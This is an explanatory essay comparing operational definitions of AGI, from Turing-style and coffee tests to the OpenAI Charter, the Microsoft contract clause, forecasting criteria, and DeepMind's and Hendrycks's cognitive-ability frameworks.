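# Operational definitions of AGI and the proposal that an AGI must design and deploy its own successor

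## What AGI means and what makes a definition operational

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Several leading AI companies have named it as their goal. But people haven't agreed on a threshold, and by 2026 some serious people held that AGI had already arrived while others put it a decade or more away. Much of that disagreement comes from differing definitions. Two researchers can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI, because one means a machine that converses as a person would and the other means a machine that can design, build and deploy its own successor without human help.

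### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that advanced AI would let a state automate both its factories and its armies. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to do work such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

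The term spread from a second coinage about five years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't much love it. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that implied every existing system was "weak", which seemed insulting to the builders of a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

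"General" marked a contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one job. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives reading zip codes and filtering spam as examples. Superintelligence means AI far smarter than people in most or all respects. The line between AGI and superintelligence is as vague as the line between narrow AI and AGI, because a system that matched the best human in every field would exceed any single person.

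In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research when the term AGI was new, calls it a pejorative because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that some abilities interfere with each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, a definition of AGI can only be a list of tasks that somebody has chosen.

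The list has changed over the years. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks as robots kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Tests with a procedure and a pass mark

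An operational definition states a procedure and the result that counts, so that people who disagree can settle the dispute by carrying it out. "Human-level intelligence" gives only a rough idea of what to look for. The idea of operational definitions goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations. He had a practical reason to care, because his laboratory reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, and he had to work out how to measure them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

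Philosophers now regard the strict doctrine as extreme, but one of Bridgman's warnings still applies to AGI. He thought that length measured with a ruler and distance inferred from the travel time of light are strictly two concepts, and that giving them one name is justified only because the two procedures agree wherever both can be used. Rival tests for AGI do not agree in this way.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already done something similar for machine intelligence. He wrote that answering "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the words would turn it into an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then has to decide which is the person. Later organizers had to supply the details. One example is the Loebner Prize, a contest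 built on Turing's game. According to *What is AGI?*, an early-2010s post by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its top award would have gone to a program that fooled half the judges over 30 minutes and could interpret sound and images.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a different setup. Their interrogators, who were students and paid online participants, exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. A machine passed if interrogators could not identify the human more often than chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, was judged to be the human in 73% of its games. Without the persona, it was judged to be the human in 36%, and the students could reliably tell it from a person but the online participants could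 not. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was judged to be the human in 23%, which suggests that the interrogators were not just guessing.

So the same model can pass or fail depending on its instructions, and even a clear verdict doesn't establish what the test measures. Small talk came up in 61% of the games, and interrogators justified their choices by style and conversational flow much more often than by knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That ability is real and worrying, but it falls some way short of general intelligence. Chess is an earlier example of a clear test that turned out not to require general intelligence. Beating a grandmaster has a clear procedure and pass mark, and MIRI recalls that leading researchers of the 1950s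 thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, but the machine that eventually succeeded was a narrow system.

The coffee test has the opposite weakness. It describes everyday competence well but sets no pass mark. Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a robot might count as generally intelligent if it could go into an average American house and make coffee, finding the machine and the coffee and working out the buttons for itself. They took the idea from a 2007 prediction by Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, that nobody would ever build such a robot. They didn't specify how many houses the robot must succeed in, how long it may take or how many things it may break. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced in September that his company had rented 30 homes and that its humanoid was doing tasks in them without new training.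 Even if a robot made coffee in all 30, people could still dispute whether it had passed the test.

### Four choices behind every definition

A test of "human-level" ability requires choosing whom to compare the machine with, such as an untrained adult, the median worker in an occupation, a leading specialist or all of humanity together. MIRI considered giving machines a vocational exam for every economically important job, but conceded that this was a little unfair because probably no single human could pass a long list of these exams.

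The choice of tasks matters as much. A definition that excludes physical work is much easier to meet, and results from written tests may not carry over to physical tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first using written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests. In the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use, but a definition limited to text would miss the gap between the two formats.

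An operational definition must also specify reliability and cost. A model that succeeds on half its attempts may work well as a research assistant but not as a bookkeeper. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle to run on a set of visual reasoning problems in an efficient mode, and could cost about $3,000 in another. Whether o3 "could do" such puzzles therefore depended partly on the budget.

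The remaining choice is whether to require that a system be able to do the work or that it actually be used to do it. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, first proposed requiring machines to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. He later required only that they be able to automate those jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. A system can meet the ability standard years before it meets the use standard, because employers may be slow to adopt it or the law may forbid it.

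A hypothetical system, Alder, illustrates the effect of these choices. Researchers give it 1,000 desk tasks from 100 occupations. With one attempt per task, it matches or beats the median worker on 80% of them and a worker in the top tenth of the occupation on 45%. Alder costs $20 per task, compared with $50 for a human. It cannot control a robot, and employers so far give it a tenth of the desk work in those occupations.

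| Choice | First definition | Second definition |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with whom | The median worker | The top tenth of workers |
| Which tasks | Most desk tasks | Most paid work, including physical work |
| Reliability and cost | One attempt, at no more than a worker's cost | Five successes in five attempts, at no more than a worker's cost |
| Ability or use | Ability in a test | Work the system actually does |
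| Verdict on Alder | AGI | Not AGI |

Both definitions are reasonable. The first would suit an economist who wants early warning of pressure on office wages, and the second would suit a historian who wants to date when machines took over from human experts. Changing one part of the first definition is enough to change the verdict. Alder falls short, at 45%, if the median worker is replaced with the top tenth. It fails by a wider margin if the definition keeps the median worker but counts only work that Alder actually does.

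### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers begin by collecting and filtering enormous amounts of text and computer code, and often images and sound. The model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model receives pieces of the data and predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. A failed run wastes so much computing power, or "compute", that researchers test their ideas in small experiments first.

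A pretrained model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably behave as an assistant should. Developers train it further by giving it examples of good answers to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score from a human rater or an automatic check. They then test the model for ability and dangerous behavior, and may train it again. They can release it by putting it in a chat application, selling access to programmers or publishing the weights for anyone to download. A system that built its own successor would have to manage this entire process, including deciding what to try.

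Evaluation relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets models be compared. ARC-AGI, the source of o3's expensive puzzles, is one. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, released it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few example patterns of colored squares, and the model has to work out the rule and complete a new grid. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a system picks up a skill outside its training. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there was nothing general about it.

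Other benchmarks have a different problem called contamination, where a model may score well because its developers had the questions. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing o3, which made o3's good score difficult to interpret. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in the same early-2025 article that companies' benchmark results were reasonable for comparing models but revealed little about real-world performance.

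The idea that machines could design machines is much older than any of these methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the process would repeat in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good started from a machine far above the human level, whereas the proposal that an AGI must build its own successor makes the ability to design a better machine part of what qualifies a system as AGI.

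### Whether the term is still worth using

Toner argued in 2026 that it is time to give up the term "AGI", which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People could use it and be understood while every real system was far from meeting any definition, but the best systems now meet some and fall well short of others. She blames uneven progress. If machines had advanced smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a PhD graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, without convincing everyone else. She thinks the term is actively harmful when one listener takes it to mean o3 with some software tools and another takes it to mean AI that could run civilization alone.

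She proposes naming the milestone one has in mind and saying why it matters. For example, fully automated AI research and development might set off an intelligence explosion, while AI as adaptable as a human worker might cause massive and permanent job losses. The two milestones could arrive years apart, and they call for different preparations.

But too much already depends on the word. Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, shares much of Toner's skepticism and calls AGI more a worldview than a technology. She also describes a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft in which the arrival of AGI had legal consequences, reportedly triggered by a profit figure. Forecasters have been asking experts for more than a decade when AGI will arrive, and they can tell whether expectations have changed only if the question still means the same thing. Some government policies mention AGI too.

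These uses justify keeping the word only when a definition is attached, so much of Toner's complaint still holds. The profit figure in the contract is a specific milestone of the kind she recommends, whether or not it is a good measure of intelligence. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible", so legislators also have to choose a definition and say how to test for it.

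## Definitions based on economic work and on contracts

Many people who have had to commit to a definition of AGI have chosen one based on work. Economists already measure jobs, hours and wages, and employers can usually tell whether someone has done a task properly, so such a definition seems to avoid the question of what intelligence is.

### The Charter definition

The best-known economic definition comes from the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promises there that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was close to AGI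 before anyone had built it.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct each step. A model that drafts excellent contracts does not qualify if a lawyer has to prompt it, check the drafts and send them out. But human employees also take instructions and ask questions, so the phrase can't mean working with no input, and OpenAI doesn't say how much input is too much. It also doesn't say which humans the system must outperform, or at what cost, so the definition, read literally, covers a system that does better work than a person at a hundred times the wage.

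"Most" depends on what one counts. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty do desk work for $100,000 a year each, and 60 do physical work for $40,000 each. An AI that outperforms every desk worker but can't do physical work covers 40% of the jobs but 62.5% of the wages ($4 million of $6.4 million). It is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that somebody pays for, so it includes roofing but not raising one's own children. The Charter doesn't limit the phrase to desk work, though many readers interpret it that way. METR's working definition explicitly excludes physical work and requires AI to automate nearly all other work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that last months.

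In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disputed the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, met OpenAI's definition. She said the model still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and attributed this to weaknesses in learning on the job and in long-term memory. Her evidence is now almost a year old, and models have improved a lot since. But better evidence alone would not have settled the argument, because the two sides had no agreed list of work and no pass mark.

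### OpenAI's levels and Altman's doubts

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale. Level one is chatbots. Level two is "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level three is agents, which can spend days acting on a user's behalf. Level four systems help invent new things, and a level five system can do the work of a whole organization. Executives told employees that the company was at level one and close to level two.

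A scale can record progress that a single threshold would miss. But this one lists abilities in a fixed order, and they may not arrive in that order. A system could produce a new mathematical result before anyone would trust it to run errands for a week. The reported descriptions also lack pass marks, so people could argue over each level as they do over AGI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a weakly defined term" in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. That August he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because companies and people use it differently. He mentioned one definition, a system that does a significant amount of the world's work, and pointed out that the nature of work keeps changing.

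OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides the company, used the term twice without defining it, whereas the much shorter Charter uses it 12 times.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a different term. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he called AGI imprecise and burdened with science-fiction baggage, and wrote instead about "powerful AI". He had in mind a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with these properties:

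- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
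- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei's summary was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This sets a much higher standard of quality than the Charter does, since few workers could compete with a Nobel laureate. It may require less breadth, because a brilliant scientific system could meet the description while being poor at many ordinary jobs. The last property also depends on hardware, so the same model would no longer qualify if it had too few chips to run on.

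In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun, but there is no agreed way to judge the forecast against Anthropic's list. Nobel committees award prizes for particular discoveries, often decades later, and there is no standard test for being smarter than a laureate.

### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more precise definition of AGI because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end when AGI arrived. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement used almost exactly the Charter's wording. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased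 OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) points out that a deal of this kind needs a more concrete definition.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition the previous year. OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can verify past earnings, but the reported wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, which has to be predicted. Profit is also a poor guide to intelligence, because a cheap competitor could wipe out the earnings of a highly intelligent system, and a monopoly on a narrow but useful product might make $100 billion.

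In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft that require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods; those rights would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. On an earnings call the day after the announcement, Microsoft told investors that the revenue share and its exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030".

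An independent panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or give the standard they would apply. The public therefore had only part of an operational definition, since it knew that a panel would decide but not what would count as AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

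Two months later they dropped the idea. Under the terms of April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

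According to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), published in late October, Microsoft made about $10 billion in one quarter from its agreements with OpenAI, close to 11% of its revenue. Such large sums help to explain the change, because they give the companies good reason to prefer a date and a cap to a word whose meaning they might have to dispute.

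### Questions that forecasters can settle

Forecasters have a similar problem, since someone must eventually grade their predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report regularly grades its own forecasts, and it judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade the AGI prediction.

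The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts two long-running questions with detailed criteria. The easier one is when a "weakly general" AI system will appear. A single system must pass a text-only Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. It must also score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns in sentences refer to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Finally, it must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of the first level within 100 hours of play.

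The harder question drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question, reproduces the criteria:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to unmask it.
- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari.
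- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A single unified system has to do all this, so combining four specialized programs would not count. Any of three things would settle the question: a demonstration, a credible statement from the developer that its system could do these things, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts.

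In October 2025, the median forecast for the weaker milestone in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. A year later it had barely changed, to September 2027. Over the same year, the median for the harder milestone moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Both questions have clear criteria, but neither requires that the system be able to hold down a job. Systems that can pass exams and build a model car may also have that ability, or these tasks may, like chess, be possible without it.

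The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system is measured against human performance in 2025 and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A system that met this standard in all occupations but one would not qualify.

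| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical task | None | Assembling a model car | None |
| Limit on cost | None | None | Five times human labor |
| Must be on the market | No | No | Yes |
| Median forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates in the last column are easy to misread because they are conditional. The panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80%. They then estimated the year, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because multiplying medians from separate questions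 isn't strictly valid.

The answer also depends on opinion, since a majority of the panel decides it. Turing wanted to avoid settling the matter by a poll, though this poll has written criteria. A footnote in the same publication describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and the best performer in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile. The panel may also be slow to expect progress. In the same survey, which closed on May 11, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours on May 8.

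Other tests measure how well a system does a job. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes giving a computer or a skilled professional several days of remote work that a judge has designed in secret. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-center operator and then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Keeping the work secret stops developers from tuning their models to it, as they can with published benchmarks. But performance on one job is weak evidence of generality, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs or judges would be enough.

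The Manifold market *In what year will we have AGI?* bases its definition on a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that employers could use in place of a person. Such a worker counts as AGI once using one commonly makes more sense than hiring a human, so a slow one can qualify if it is cheap enough. The market's creator, who is also betting in it, admits that they don't yet know the exact threshold.

### An undeployed system

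Suppose a company builds a system that could outperform people in nearly every occupation, but keeps it on its own servers for fear of misuse. This system is AGI under the Charter wording but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's, because nobody can buy it. An economist studying wages could reasonably ignore the system until it goes on sale, but a government worried that spies might steal it would need to consider it before then.

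Cotra prefers a milestone that does depend on deployment. She proposes asking when there will be a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with their supporting robots, factories and power plants, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. A capable system might not qualify if nobody had put it in charge of power plants, which Cotra considers an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations quickly once they can, and anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her about something important.

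Even widespread use might leave many people employed. The median forecast on Metaculus is that about 40% of the US population will be employed five years after AGI arrives, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. This is weak evidence, since only 28 people have answered.

### Work that loses its price

Automation tends to lower the price of the work it takes over, so an AI can stop meeting a definition based on economic value without losing any ability. In the imaginary economy of 100 workers, the AI covered 62.5% of wages. Suppose companies use it for every desk job and the price of desk work falls by 90%. Desk work is then worth $400,000 a year, while physical work is still worth $2.4 million. The AI now covers about 14% of the total, so it no longer does "most economically valuable work".

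The usual remedy is to fix a base year. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for human performance, but not for the cost of human labor. It lets an AI cost up to five times as much as a person, so if a person charges $50 for a task, the AI may cost up to $250. If competition from AI pushes the person's price down to $10, the limit drops to $50, and an AI that costs $100 per task no longer qualifies. Fixing wages at their 2025 level would solve this, though no base year can cover occupations that don't exist yet.

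Another remedy is to ask what an employer would give up. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test doesn't depend on the price of code. But dependence on a tool doesn't prove that the tool can replace people. An accounting firm might sooner lose its junior staff than its computers, even though a spreadsheet can't do an accountant's job. Definitions that score mental abilities, such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), avoid prices altogether.

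### Physical jobs

Leaving out physical work makes a test easier to run, but the boundary is hard to draw. A primary-school teacher spends much of the day explaining things, but also separates fighting children and notices who looks ill. Whether a system has beaten people in every "primarily non-physical" occupation could depend on whether teaching counts as one. A test that includes physical work has to specify how much. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* requires a machine that can act on the physical world through a body, while Metaculus requires the assembly of one model car. A robot with the dexterity to assemble the car might still be unable to lift a patient out of bed safely.

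Cotra's milestone goes furthest in this direction, because the machines would need to mine quartz, make chips and keep the power on. In most respects this is harder than beating office workers, yet she thinks it more likely than not by early 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave the office milestone only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Since the harder milestone has the earlier date, different definitions can't explain the gap, and Cotra and the median expert disagree about how fast AI will improve.

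## Definitions based on mental abilities and on learning

Several groups of researchers have defined AGI by adapting psychologists' methods for measuring mental abilities. These definitions avoid the trouble with prices, but they depend on which abilities the researchers choose and on whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) compares nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, regardless of its mechanism or whether it is conscious. It should cover how many tasks the system can do and how well. The tasks should be mental ones, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they should resemble things that people value in real life.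 A system should qualify by demonstrating that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
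| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes) | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most mental tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They thought Competent AGI was the closest match to most earlier definitions. They placed the labor replacement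 described in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

"Levels of AGI" does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. It suggests that the required share would probably be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. A system's level can depend on that share. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 99th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 90th, 70th, 60th, 50th and 20th percentiles. If "most" means six tests, it is an Expert AGI. If "most" means nine, it is only Competent, and if all ten are required, it is still Emerging.

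The grid also has only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace them with five steps, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that DeepMind wrote the framework and no outside body has a fixed procedure for choosing the benchmarks or revising the levels, so a company could grade its own models by rules it can change.

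### Ten faculties and no single score

A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

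Evaluators would give the system a wide range of private tests for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tests and results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the evaluators would calculate what percentage of them the system beat in each faculty. These adults are much easier to beat at programming or law than the 2023 comparison group, which consisted of people skilled at each task.

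Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, but they say that a system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share must be larger, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

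The framework has no scores yet, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to create such tests. The framework does not treat creativity as a separate faculty, because people disagree about how to judge it, although DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants an AGI to be capable of invention.

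Tools also complicate testing. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. But companies sell models together with tools, and outsiders often can't separate the two. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system and giving the human volunteers the same tools.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than DeepMind by scoring actual models. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what that includes, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests.

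The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of test scores that rise and fall together across many people. For example, a person who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, but the link with a test of reaction time is weaker. The theory arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow skills such as scanning a maze at the bottom.

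Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each a weight of 10%:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
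| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The score for each area is the sum of the scores for its parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, working out what other people know 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. A typical adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player infers the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 earned full marks for everything in this area except induction, where it got 2 points, and adaptation, where it got none. Its total for the area was 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7, and adding its scores for all ten areas gives 57.

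GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage means that it couldn't reliably learn something new and keep it, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or a format its user asked for earlier in the week. A system with the same zero and full marks in the other nine areas would score 90%, so it would look almost finished even though it couldn't reliably retain what it learned from one day to the next. This happens because adding the scores lets points in one area replace points in another. In most jobs, being better at calculus doesn't make up for forgetting what a client said. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point themselves and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

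Other ways of combining the scores also have problems. Scoring a system by its weakest area would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, hiding the large improvement between them. The weights are also a matter of judgment. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%.

Researchers disagree about whether a workaround for missing memory should count. Developers give a model a huge amount of text to read at the start of each task, or let it search through stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Under DeepMind's principle that only results matter, a model with excellent notes could be said to have memory just as much as a model that updated its own weights. If notes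 do fail on long jobs, a test lasting several weeks would show it under either view.

A more basic doubt is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so psychologists can infer a lot from a few tests. GPT-5 could do calculus but could not remember yesterday's conversation. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether human tests were valid for machines.

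The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so the 57% score is weak evidence about current models. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may disagree because the definition specifies kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI that does all AI research and development without people as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI.

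### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a list of skills is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. A program that needs ten million games to play chess well is a worse learner than a child who plays as well after a few hundred. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience, taking into account what it knew at the start. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, defines AGI similarly in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

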